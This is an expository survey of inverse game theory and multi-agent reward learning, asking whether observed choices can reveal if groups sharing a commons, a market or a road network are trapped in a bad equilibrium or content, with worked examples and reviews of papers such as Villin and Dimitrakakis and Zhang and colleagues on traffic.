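Real observers have far less data than Sprumont's. With 100 households, each free, forced to burn or forbidden to burn, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, Galambos (2011) studied observers who see only some of them. A computer can efficiently check whether Nash equilibrium could explain the choices if the data include, for every observed situation, the simpler ones in which all but one player's actions are fixed. With an arbitrary collection of situations, the problem is NP-complete even for two players, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the data grow. The problem is hard because when a pair of actions was available but not chosen, at least one player must have had a better action, and the observer may not know which player or which action.

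*Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains* (Carvajal, 2004) considers any finite number of players who each choose a number within limits, such as hours spent fishing. The observer has a finite list of past limits and choices, which need not include every equilibrium. Nash equilibrium rules out some of these lists. If a fisher chose 30 hours when he could work 20 to 40, and 35 hours when he could work 25 to 45, he contradicted himself, since both choices were open to him both times. But this holds only if every other fisher worked exactly the same hours on both occasions, which will almost never happen when hours can vary continuously. Carvajal therefore expects real data to pass his test whether or not people are playing an equilibrium. He also concludes that no finite set of such data can rule out efficient cooperation.

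Sprumont assumes an observer with more data than is realistic, and Carvajal's observer has too little to test much. Neither observer can rule out that a trapped group is content. But Sprumont and Carvajal both allow very flexible preferences, and an observer willing to assume more about what people care about can learn more.

### Assumptions that separate the two explanations

An observer may know the material payoffs. If doctors establish that each chimney costs every household 1 in medical bills and lost work, then d is 1 and the town is trapped. This works only if the households care about little besides those costs. Lee (2011) points out in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* that people may care about how much they earn relative to one another. Suppose Ana and Ben each value only the gap between their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The gap is 4 in favour of a person who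 takes alone, and zero if both do the same thing. Each still does better by taking, whatever the other does, but both taking and both restraining are now worth 0 to each of them, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to restrain.

Lee also found the extra condition that behaviour must satisfy to fit a game of pure conflict. If the players select two different outcomes in the same situation, they must also select the outcomes that combine one player's choice from either outcome with the other player's choice from the other. Ana and Ben satisfy this condition automatically because they select only one outcome in each situation. The test therefore can't distinguish rivals who want to come out ahead from herders who want green grass.

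Another useful assumption is that people care about outcomes and not about the acts that produce them. On the enclosed fields next to Lloyd's commons, a herder bore all the damage that his extra cattle did. If he kept a small herd there, he must have valued the grass more than the additional animals. The observer can extend this conclusion to the common only by assuming that the herder cares about cattle and grass in the same way in both places. If he might enjoy the act of putting cattle on the common, the observer can't infer his preferences there from what he does on the enclosed field. Inferring preferences by observing the same people in several groups requires a similar assumption.

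Costs can also vary. Suppose the price of clean fuel falls, so that burning dirty fuel saves less. Households in the town of 100 keep burning it until the saving drops below 1, then all stop. The observer learns that d is 1, works out that each household was losing 90 when the saving was 10, and concludes that they were trapped.

In the town of 100,000, where d is 0.001, the households stop burning only when the saving drops below 0.001. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the saving is zero, they burn 49.975 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if smoke is harmless. An observer would need about 16 million choices for that difference to be twice the standard error. More data can solve this problem of precision. When the saving was always 10, the problem was identification, or whether any amount of the available data could single out one set of preferences.

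But the town of 100 would also have stopped burning when the saving fell below 1 if the households had been cooperating all along and each chimney did only 0.01 of harm to each household. A cooperating town counts the harm to all 100 households, which comes to 1 per chimney, so it stops when the saving falls below 1. If the saving falls for only some households, the same ones stop under either explanation.

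| | Each household for itself | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from each chimney (d) | 1 | 0.01 |
| A household burns if its saving is above | 1 | 1 |
| Each household's payoff when all save 10 and burn | −90 | 9 |
| The town is | trapped | content |

So the observer must also know whether the households can act together. It would help to know whether the town has a council that can ban fuels, or to have a rough independent estimate of how harmful the smoke is. In a vote on a ban, the households could say directly whether they want the joint change.

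### Are they cooperating?

Economists face a version of this problem when they look for collusion between firms. *Testing Collusion and Cooperation in Binary Choice Games* (Xie, 2023), a Bank of Canada working paper, studies decisions with two options, such as whether to open a shop in a town. Xie defines cooperation as choosing actions that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. The paper shows that researchers cannot distinguish cooperation from equilibrium play in which each player appears to have the same effect on the other's payoff and the players select the most efficient equilibrium when there is more than one.

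Suppose one retailer would earn 5 from a shop if it were alone in a town, and another would earn 3. If both open, each earns 2 less. If they decide separately, both open, since the weaker retailer still earns 1. If they decide together, they open only the stronger retailer's shop, because it would earn 5 alone, while two shops would earn 4 in total. A researcher who assumes they decide separately has to explain why the weaker retailer stays out of a town where it could make money, and will conclude that competition is fiercer than it is. The data will fit a loss of 4 for each retailer from competition, the sum of the two true losses, and the weaker retailer would then lose 1 by opening.

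Xie applied the test to the American discount chains Walmart and Kmart. Earlier estimates by Jia (2008) were consistent with the chains having equal effects on each other, a possible sign of collusion. Xie strongly rejected the hypothesis that both this condition and the condition about efficient equilibria held, so the chains were probably not coordinating where they opened stores.

The test is better at ruling out cooperation than at finding it. If the data satisfy both conditions, the firms may be cooperating, or they may be competitors who happen to be equally matched. Xie suggests that equal effects are strong evidence of collusion when researchers are confident that the players differ, since the equality would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. Herders with similar cattle on one pasture are likely to have equal effects on one another whether or not they cooperate, so finding equal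 effects would reveal little about which they are doing.

Choosing the wrong model of how people interact can also reverse the resulting advice. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, give an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. The firms might be playing a Nash equilibrium, with the more profitable one entering when there is room for only one. Or they might be cautious, and stay out whenever they can't work out what the other will do. Both explanations can predict exactly the same frequency of every outcome if each uses a different estimate of how much competition hurts the firms. Suppose the government offers one firm a subsidy for entering markets that the other stays out of. The subsidy leaves fewer markets without service if the firms are playing the equilibrium, but it may leave more without service if they are cautious, because it creates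 more cases in which each firm is afraid that the other will enter.

Kashaev and Salcedo show that researchers can separate such explanations if they observe a factor that affects only one firm's payoff. One candidate is the distance from a market to an airline's existing network. The factor must vary widely (without limit, in the formal result), and the method also requires assumptions about factors that researchers don't observe. Under these conditions, researchers can use the data to tell whether the choices came from Nash equilibrium. They can also distinguish some forms of collusion, but if they allow for collusion, they can no longer determine all of the payoffs from the data.

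These results don't carry over easily to smoke. Kashaev and Salcedo set the payoff of a firm that stays out of a market to zero, whatever its rival does. That is reasonable for a firm, which earns nothing in a market it never entered. But a household that gives up the dirty fuel still breathes its neighbours' smoke, and the harm from that smoke determines whether the households are trapped or prefer things as they are. A researcher who had proved that the households were playing a Nash equilibrium would still need to find out how large that harm was.

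### Keeping every answer that fits

A learner can also keep every explanation that fits the observed choices instead of picking one. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that observes two players in a Nash equilibrium and tries to recover the feasible payoff set, which contains every combination of payoffs that would make their behaviour an equilibrium. This set always includes the combination in which every outcome is worth zero to both players.

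Suppose the learner sees Ana and Ben both take, season after season. The learner has eight payoffs to infer, one for each person in each of the four outcomes. The behaviour implies only that Ana doesn't do better by restraining while Ben takes, and that Ben doesn't do better by restraining while Ana takes. Four of the eight payoffs could be anything, including what each would get if both restrained. If every combination of payoffs within some fixed range is equally likely to begin with, both herders would prefer joint restraint to joint taking in one ninth of the combinations that remain. A learner with no other knowledge would therefore usually conclude that the herders were not trapped, although the one-ninth figure is not an estimate of how common traps are.

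Barbara and colleagues worked out how many observations the learner needs to estimate this set. If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed number is always enough. If Ana always takes, taking must be at least as good for her as restraining. If her equilibrium strategy has her restrain once in a million seasons, the two must be exactly as good as each other. A learner that has watched a thousand seasons can't tell these cases apart. The problem becomes manageable if players use each of their chosen actions with at least some minimum probability, or if the learner allows them to be slightly off equilibrium. The number of observations needed then grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

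All this data improves the learner's estimate of the set's boundaries but doesn't make the set smaller. With unlimited observations of Ana and Ben taking, the learner would know the set exactly, but the set would still contain both the prisoner's dilemma and the contented herders' game.

Keeping the whole set of possible payoffs is more honest than picking one answer, and it lets the learner use other evidence later. It also avoids a danger that Barbara and colleagues describe, citing Freihaut and Ramponi (2024). If a learner settles on approximate payoffs and computes a new equilibrium from them, that equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad in the real game, unless further restrictions hold, such as the game having only one equilibrium. But someone who has to decide whether to limit herds on the pasture can't act on the whole set, because a limit would be better under some of the payoffs and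 worse under others.

### When people may also be irrational

Even one person's choices are ambiguous evidence of what that person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour doesn't determine both what an agent wants and how rationally the agent pursues it. A brilliant chess player who wants to win makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing. Someone with no goals who follows fixed habits could make them too. The paper also shows that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. Inferring preferences therefore requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

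For the chess player, it would be enough to assume that people are usually good at getting what they want. That assumption doesn't help with the town, because the households are perfectly rational whether they are trapped at d = 1 or content at d = 0.01. If the learner applies the assumption to the town as a whole, it will conclude that the town wants its smoke, as in the single-agent reading.

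## What do learning methods that model several agents recover?

To build an algorithm that learns rewards from games, designers usually choose a solution concept (a rule for what counts as a stable outcome), such as Nash equilibrium. They turn it into a condition on the unknown rewards, usually that no agent could gain by deviating. The algorithm then searches for rewards that come as close as possible to meeting the condition, given what the agents did. In the smoky town, every value of d, the harm from each chimney, meets the condition up to the saving of 10. Some methods report all the rewards that meet it, and others need more assumptions or data to choose among them.

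*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2015) showed that a computer can find suitable rewards efficiently in many games, including congestion games, if the rewards have few parameters. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) addresses larger games that unfold over time. Its method trains simulated agents alongside a neural network that learns to distinguish their behaviour from the real agents', and extracts the rewards from that network.

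The rewards a method recovers depend on the solution concept it assumes. Suppose two drivers keep meeting at a crossing with no signals. Each would like to go while the other waits, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. An observer sees that exactly one of them goes each time, and that each goes about half the time. If they were choosing independently, they would collide about a quarter of the time. A correlated equilibrium easily explains the pattern because it allows for a shared signal, such as who arrived first. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) built one estimator on this idea and another on drivers who keep adjusting, with some error, to each other's last move. They tested both on games of this kind and on simulated traffic, and found that each had advantages in interpretability, ease of computation or the range of behaviour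 it could describe. A method that assumes the wrong concept has to distort the rewards to fit the behaviour, as happened with the researcher who mistook two cooperating retailers for fierce competitors.

### Self-interest and concern for others

People who share a resource may also care about one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for this by giving each agent i in a group of n a reward with two parts:

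Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the sum of the other members' r) / (n − 1)

Here rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, and λᵢ is the weight it puts on the average of what the others want for themselves. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with a positive λ tends to help, and one with a negative λ will give up some of what it wants for itself to harm others. If everyone's λ is −1, the resulting rewards always sum to zero and the game is pure conflict. If everyone's λ is n − 1, they all pursue the sum of what each agent wants for itself.

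This model covers both explanations of the smoky town. Burning costs a household d directly and another λd through its concern for its neighbours, so it burns if the saving is above d(1 + λ). The trapped town that stopped burning when the saving fell below 1 has λ = 0 and d = 1, and the contented town that did the same has λ = 99 and d = 0.01. A learner that could recover λ and r separately would know which town it was looking at. (A λ of 1 wouldn't free the town from its trap. It gives the 99 neighbours together as much weight as the household gives itself, so with d = 1 the household counts 2 of harm and still burns to save 10.)

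The model simplifies by assuming that agents know what the others want, that each agent has the same λ towards everybody, and that what an agent wants for itself depends only on its own action and the state of the environment. Under the last assumption, a household can dislike smoky air but not a neighbour's fire itself.

The assumption about the state matters a lot because it ties a household's view of its neighbours' smoke to its view of its own smoke, as does using the single number d for both harms.

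### Why one group isn't enough

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the observed agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each is Boltzmann-rational given how likely the others are to take each action. They prove that seeing one group in such an equilibrium leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even if the learner already knows every λ. The learner can attach any number φ(s) to each state s and add the following to an agent's reward without changing its behaviour:

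γ × (the expected φ of the next state) − φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose φ is 5 for smoky air and 0 for clean air. The household then receives a bonus for moving towards smoke and pays it back once the smoke is there, so it gains nothing by changing what it does.

But the bonus is calculated from what the neighbours were doing when the learner watched them. If they all changed their behaviour as well, the bonuses and repayments would no longer cancel. A learner could therefore predict every household's choices perfectly and still misjudge what the household would gain if the whole town switched fuel. (Villin and Dimitrakakis don't mention this, but it follows from their formula.)

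Their remedy is to watch the same agents in different groups. For example, one household might move to a street where everyone else has air filters and smoke does them no harm. If the household is selfish, with d = 1, it still stops burning when the saving falls below 1. If it was burning less out of concern for its neighbours, with d = 0.01, it now goes on burning until the saving falls below 0.01, so the learner can tell which motive it had.

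In this example, somebody has told the learner about the filters. In general it also has to infer what the neighbours want, so it needs to see each of them in two groups too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that for n + 1 agents observed in groups of n, this is enough to determine every λ exactly and every agent's own rewards up to a constant. In the best case, three groups are enough. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to the reward for every outcome doesn't change which one the agent prefers. A learner with this information could work out what each agent would gain from any joint change, and so could recognise a trap.

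The theorem has a condition on the rank of a matrix. Roughly, the consequences of an agent's actions must differ enough between its two groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis say this is hard to check in practice, particularly when people make mistakes or the observer doesn't know how consistent they are.

They also describe quantal response equilibria as unique for given rewards, which isn't true of every game. Ana and Ben's assurance game, where joint restraint is best for both, has three such equilibria when β = 4, with each herder restraining about 98, 50 or 2 per cent of the time. This has little effect on the theorem, which works backwards from an equilibrium that the learner has seen. But an algorithm that tests candidate rewards by computing one equilibrium could reject the true rewards if that equilibrium differs from the one the learner saw.

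### Random games and a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two algorithms that can use data from several groups. Direct Reward Posterior (DRP) computes the quantal response equilibrium for candidate rewards and calculates how likely the observed actions would be in that equilibrium. Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior (PORP) first estimates how each agent behaves, then gives more probability to rewards under which that behaviour is close to a sensible response to the other agents. PORP doesn't need to assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium, and it is much faster than DRP.

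The first experiments used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which made four possible groups. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four. The researchers compared their algorithms with the method of Yu and colleagues and with Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL), another inverse method, after adapting both to the altruism model. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

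| Method | Groups observed | Error in estimated altruism |
|---|---|---|
| PORP | 4 | 0.024 |
| PORP | 1 | 0.352 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 1 | 3.313 |

Using data from four groups reduced PORP's error in altruism about fifteenfold and its error in the agents' own rewards about sevenfold. The two older methods used data from only one group, so part of their disadvantage comes from the data. But PORP and DRP also outperformed them with one group, even though the older methods were given the agents' level of consistency and the new ones had to estimate it.

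DRP did surprisingly well with a single group, since in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its prior over rewards probably helped, because when the researchers made that prior nearly uniform, the estimates of the agents' own rewards became no better than guesses. DRP was less reliable in four-player games, where observing five groups greatly improved the estimates.

The second test was a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs at a time share a small kitchen, where they can pass each other ingredients or get in each other's way. Of the three chefs, one wants to deliver soup, one wants to cook it and one wants to do both. All are selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the learned rewards, and varied its λ from hostile to very kind. They then measured how far the remaining chef's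 welfare differed from what it would have been with a partner that knew the true rewards.

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Error in the chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs observed | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair observed | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair observed | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

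PORP produced a helpful partner after learning from three pairs of chefs, even though none of the chefs had ever been helpful. With MAMQL, making the AI kinder didn't improve the chef's welfare, and sometimes reduced it. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to entangled estimates, in which the learner hasn't separated what a chef wants for himself from how he feels about his colleague. A kinder AI gives more weight to its estimate of the chef's wishes, so it can do more damage when that estimate is wrong.

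### Which commons come in several groups?

Villin and Dimitrakakis didn't study a commons, so applying their theorem to one is an inference. The theorem requires the same person to be in two groups, so it isn't enough to have many pastures and fishing grounds whose users behave differently. Someone who fishes in two grounds would meet the requirement. If a herder has spent his life in one village, an observer who compares him with a herder from the next village has to assume that the two want the same things.

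The assumption that people have the same λ towards everyone may also fail. A fisher may hold back for the sake of his cousins but not for strangers. Or he may hold back at home only because the harbour committee would fine him, in which case he'll appear altruistic there and selfish elsewhere.

The atmosphere is harder still because everyone shares it, so there is only one group of users to observe. Changes over time might partly replace a second group. The rank condition depends on how the other agents behave, not on who they are, so a decade in which the neighbours burned coal and a decade in which they had mostly stopped could serve as two groups. But the observer would have to assume that people's own preferences stayed the same across both decades, and attitudes to smoke may well change when the amount of smoke does.

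Group size also matters. If a person's actions had no effect on the state of the air, all of their options would lead to the same future, and the rank condition would fail however many groups the learner observed. One household among billions has almost no effect. The condition could still hold in theory, but the learner would need a vast amount of data, as it did in the town of 100,000. Treating countries as the agents would make each agent's effect larger, but the learner would still have only one atmosphere to observe. The method is therefore most promising for small fisheries and pastures whose users sometimes move.

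### When the observed outcome isn't quite an equilibrium

Real data contain mistakes, both by the people observed and by whoever recorded them. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) therefore doesn't require the observed outcome to be an exact equilibrium. It measures how much each player could have gained by switching to its best response while the others stayed put, and adds up these gains. The algorithm searches for the rewards that minimize this total, averaged over the observations. It only has to compute one player's best response at a time, which is usually much easier than computing an equilibrium.

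An older approach uses the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action, which should be zero at an equilibrium unless the player has reached a limit. Feik and colleagues compared it with the new method on simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. They generated 50 industries, each with 20 firms selling in seven markets, and gave the learner 20 noisy observations of each industry. Both methods predicted the firms' output almost perfectly when there was hardly any noise. Once the noise passed about 5 per cent of the size of the observed quantities, the older method's predictions became much worse, while the new method's declined only gradually. When there was a lot of noise, more data made the older method's predictions worse.

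Feik and colleagues note that a learner can predict perfectly with the wrong reward parameters, because several sets of parameters may fit the same equilibria. For instance, when all 100 households burn, the total is zero for both the trapped town and the contented one.

Noise can also make a town look trapped when it isn't. Suppose the records wrongly show five of the 100 households using clean fuel. At any d below 10, each of those five seems to be giving up a gain of 10 − d. The total falls to zero only at d = 10, where households are indifferent between the fuels and any behaviour is an equilibrium. The learner would therefore estimate d as 10, which implies that the town is trapped, even if the true value was 0.01 and everyone was content. Feik and colleagues prove that the new method is identical to the old one when a player's payoff is linear in its own action, so the new method has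 no advantage here. The firms in their experiment had rising costs, which made their payoffs nonlinear.

### Learning by changing the situation

Collecting more observations of the same behaviour may not help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader wants to learn enough about the follower's rewards to choose a good strategy. The paper proves that in some games, a leader that only sees responses to one fixed strategy can't be confident of getting below a certain loss, even with unlimited data. Two sets of rewards may lead the follower to respond identically to that strategy but quite differently to another.

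Their algorithm therefore experiments. At each step, the leader picks the strategy whose response should reveal the most about the follower's rewards, given what it has learned so far. After a warm-up period, the leader's expected loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. No algorithm can improve on this rate by much. In a simulated anti-poaching game, where rangers choose patrols and poachers respond, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, even though some had the advantage of observing play from a precomputed equilibrium.

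A fisheries authority could use the same idea by varying its limits or patrols and watching how fishers respond. But Bergerault and colleagues sought only rewards that are good enough for the leader's decisions, which doesn't require finding out how the follower feels about those decisions. The follower's responses give no information about any part of its reward that depends only on what the leader does, just as Ana's choices gave none about the value of Ben's restraint. So the authority could learn to predict what fishers would do under a strict limit without learning whether they'd be glad of it, unless its assumptions about what fishers care about already determined the answer.

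### When the payoff rule is unknown

The methods above assume that the learner knows how the game works and needs to find out what the agents want. Inverse mechanism learning instead infers the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as an online platform's secret bonus formula or a city's road toll system. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) infers such a rule by observing agents as they learn how to act under it.

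Each agent in the model keeps a score for every available action. After each round, it works out what every action would have earned given what the others just did, and moves its scores a little towards those amounts. It then chooses actions with higher scores more often. To test a candidate rule for what actions earn, the algorithm calculates these hypothetical earnings from it, simulates how the scores would change, and checks how well they predict the agents' next actions. It then adjusts the rule to improve the predictions. Watching agents before they settle is useful because they try combinations of actions that they'd later avoid.

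This could help with a commons, since a hidden subsidy for fuel or fishing boats can explain a bad outcome even if no one has unusual tastes. But the method attributes everything to the rule, so if an agent enjoyed one of the actions, it would infer that the rule included a bonus for that action.

An and Du prove that choices reveal only the differences between an agent's payoffs from its own actions, for each combination of actions by the others. Adding the same amount to all of those payoffs doesn't change the differences, so choices don't reveal that amount. It may vary with what the others do, and it can include the harm that other people's actions cause. To get a unique answer, An and Du suggest requiring each agent's payoffs to sum to zero across its own actions, for every combination of the others' actions.

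In Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, when Ben restrains, Ana gets 3 for restraining and 4 for taking, which this convention changes to −0.5 and 0.5. When he takes, her payoffs of 0 and 1 also become −0.5 and 0.5. Joint restraint is now worth −0.5 to each of them and joint taking 0.5, when the true values are 3 and 1. The convention doesn't affect predictions of what they'll do, but anyone who used the adjusted payoffs to judge welfare would conclude that the herders were content.

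An and Du tested the method on randomly generated rules, congestion charges, subsidies for a public good, and games with up to 300 agents. It recovered payoff differences well in all of them. It did much worse, especially at predicting behaviour in new conditions, when the researchers gave it a wrong model of how the agents learn. For congestion and public goods, the most accurate method was one that was given the form of the rule in advance, for instance that everyone's benefit depends on total contributions. Such knowledge can also determine the hidden constant, as knowing that all smoke is alike does in the town.

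### Did any of the experiments include a trap?

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) gives the clearest example. Two simulated agents share a tree with 16 apples and can ruin it by picking too many. The researchers scored recordings of the agents' behaviour by how well the group withstood disruptions, taking account of how much each agent ate, how many apples were left, how equal the shares were and how long agents went hungry. An algorithm then learned a reward function that gave higher totals to the recordings with higher scores. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their individual rewards exhausted the tree less often.

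The learner came to prefer the better outcome only because the researchers' score marked which outcomes were better. It didn't infer this from the agents' choices. The method could be useful for getting agents out of a trap, but people would have to recognise the trap without its help.

| Experiment | Was there a trap? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis, random games and kitchen | Not by design | Errors in rewards and altruism; a chef's welfare with an AI partner |
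| Feik and colleagues, competing firms | Probably, for the firms | Errors in predicted output and in parameters |
| Bergerault and colleagues, rangers and poachers | No, since one side's gain is the other's loss | The leader's loss from using the learned rewards |
| An and Du, congestion and public goods | Possibly, depending on the payoffs | Errors in payoff differences and in predicted behaviour |
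| Aguirre Salazar and colleagues, drivers at a crossing | Not when one driver goes and the other waits | Errors in parameters and fit to observed behaviour |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, shared apple tree | Yes | How well the trained agents sustained the tree |

The entry for the competing firms is inferred from standard economics. Like the competitive firms in Olson's example, firms in Cournot competition usually produce more than is best for them as a group, so they would all profit if they each cut output slightly. Feik and colleagues had the true payoffs and could have checked whether such a joint cut would also raise every firm's learned payoff, but they measured prediction and parameter errors instead.

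None of these six evaluations was designed to test whether a learner that sees only choices would rank a better joint outcome above the one it observed. The kitchen experiment came closest, because it tested the learned rewards in situations that the chefs had never produced. But only the AI changed its behaviour for the chef's benefit, and the researchers didn't examine whether two chefs would both prefer a different way of working together.

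Researchers could easily test this directly with simulated agents, because they set the true payoffs themselves. One set of agents would play the prisoner's dilemma and another the contented herders' game, and the learner would see only what the agents did. The researchers would then have it estimate how much each agent would gain if everyone restrained. The correct answer is 2 for each herder in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 for each contented herder. A learner that gave the same answer for both would fail the test, however well it predicted their choices.

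## What do traffic jams reveal about drivers?

Researchers can't look up a real driver's true payoffs, as they can with simulated agents. But roads are easier to study than most commons, because engineers can measure how much a road slows as it fills, and several cities have changed the incentives of all their drivers at once by charging them to enter the centre.

The standard example of a wasteful traffic pattern goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads join a suburb to a city. The first is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The second is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. As long as anyone is on the first road, the second is faster, so drivers keep switching to it until everyone is on it and it also takes 1 hour. If half the drivers used each road, the trip would still take 1 hour on the first but only half an hour on the second, for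 an average of 0.75 hours.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) use the same roads in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, with the numbers multiplied by ten, and point out that no driver is faster in the equilibrium than with the even split. Drivers on the first road don't gain from the split, so not everybody prefers it. If drivers take turns on the first road, each averages 0.75 hours and everybody prefers the split.

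Suppose a learner sees everyone on the second road and assumes that a planner put them there to minimise total travel time. The average time is (1 − x) + x², which is lowest at x = ½. To explain why x is 1 instead, the learner can add a penalty of c hours for each driver on the first road. The average, including the penalty, is then (1 − x)(1 + c) + x², which is lowest at x = 1 only if c is at least 1. The learner would conclude that an hour on the first road is at least as bad as two hours on the second. In fact, any of these drivers would take the first road if it saved them a minute.

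### An objective that nobody holds

Transport researchers call the outcome on Pigou's roads a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952. In this equilibrium, no route in use takes longer than any other route between the same two places. It is a Nash equilibrium among so many drivers that no single driver affects travel times. The price of anarchy is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest total that any assignment of drivers to routes could achieve. On Pigou's roads it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. According to Youn and colleagues, that is the highest possible value when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, and it can be higher when they rise more steeply.

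Wardrop equilibria have a mathematical property that makes them easy to misread. The equilibrium flows minimise this sum over all roads a:

Σ ∫₀^{xₐ} tₐ(s) ds

Here xₐ is the traffic on road a, and tₐ(s) is the travel time on that road when it carries traffic s. Moving a few cars from one route to another changes the sum by the number of cars times the difference between the two routes' travel times. So the sum can fall only while someone is on a slower route than necessary, and it reaches its minimum when nobody is. If drivers are imagined as joining each road one at a time, the sum includes the delay each driver suffers from those who joined earlier, but not the delay each driver causes them.

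On Pigou's roads, the sum is (1 − x) + x²/2, which is 0.5 when everyone takes the second road and 0.625 when drivers split evenly. A learner that treated minimizing this sum as the drivers' shared objective would rank the jam above the split. With a penalty of exactly 1 hour, the imaginary planner's cost is 2(1 − x) + x², twice this sum, which makes the invented penalty hard to detect. If roadworks double the travel time on the second road, half the drivers will move to the first, and a learner that assumes the penalty will predict exactly that. A single-agent interpretation can therefore fit the data perfectly, even after the roads change, with an objective that nobody has.

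Physicists can calculate the currents in a circuit by minimising the energy it loses. Youn and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes assume, by analogy, that traffic minimises the total travel time of all drivers.

The difference matters when a city decides whether to build a road. A new road can never raise the minimum of the sum, so a learner that took the sum for the drivers' interests would never judge a new road harmful. But a new road can make everyone slower by drawing drivers into a bottleneck, an effect called Braess's paradox. Youn and colleagues simulated trips between Harvard Square and Boston Common on a network of 246 road segments. With 10,000 vehicles an hour, trips at equilibrium took about 30 per cent longer than under the best possible routing, and closing any one of six streets would have shortened the average trip. They found seven such streets in London and twelve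 in New York. Drivers' use of a street is therefore poor evidence that having it makes them better off. Youn and colleagues calculated these flows from maps and a standard formula for delays, assuming selfish drivers, and did not observe actual traffic.

### A year of speeds in Eastern Massachusetts

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in another paper called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from real traffic. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012, along with the capacities of the roads. They worked out the price of anarchy in five steps:

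1. Convert the speeds into flows, meaning vehicles per hour, using a standard model of how speed falls as traffic thickens.
2. Estimate how many vehicles travel between each pair of places.
3. Assume that a road takes t₀ × f(z), where t₀ is its travel time when empty and z is its flow divided by its capacity. Find the increasing function f that brings the observed flows closest to a Wardrop equilibrium.
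4. Adjust the estimated trips until the equilibrium that the model predicts is close to the observed flows.
5. Keep the trips and f as they are, and compute the flows that would minimise total travel time.

In the third step, the inverse problem, closeness to equilibrium depends on the total time drivers could save by changing routes if travel times stayed as they were. Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on a benchmark model of Anaheim, California, where they knew that f(z) was 1 + 0.15z⁴. The method recovered the function closely, provided they included terms up to at least the fourth power.

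Zhang and colleagues studied three highway networks of increasing size, the largest with 258 links. For the afternoon peak in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on all three. At that value, the best routing would cut total travel time by a third. Daily figures on the middle network ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2. They also compared a Wednesday and a Sunday on the largest network. Under the best routing, travel times would have fallen in most zones, though some links would have become more congested.

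Zhang and colleagues caution that all these figures are estimates. They also treat the observed flows as the equilibrium, so when drivers take a slow route because they don't know a better one, the calculation attributes the lost time to selfishness.

The same flows could have come from drivers who were already cooperating. Suppose f is the Anaheim function, so a road at capacity takes 15 per cent longer than an empty one. The equilibrium flows on these roads would also minimise total travel time if the roads slowed only a fifth as much, by 3 per cent at capacity. This is because total travel time on the gentler roads, where f(z) is 1 + 0.03z⁴, equals the sum that selfish drivers minimise on the steeper ones. If drivers were cooperating on the gentler roads, the price of anarchy would be 1. Route choices alone can't distinguish the two cases, just as choices alone couldn't distinguish the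 smoky town that was trapped from the one that was cooperating.

With roads, however, counting and timing cars shows directly whether a full road is 15 per cent slower or 3 per cent slower. Zhang and colleagues had the speeds but calculated the flows from them, so their result depends partly on the model that connects the two. It also helps that a minute of delay is equally bad for a driver whoever causes it, just as it helped in the town to know that all smoke is alike.

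### What the study assumes about drivers

Zhang and colleagues assume that every driver wants only the fastest route. They describe their model as including user preferences, but the function they learn describes how roads slow down. If people avoid a highway because it frightens them, their avoidance can only be counted as congestion or error.

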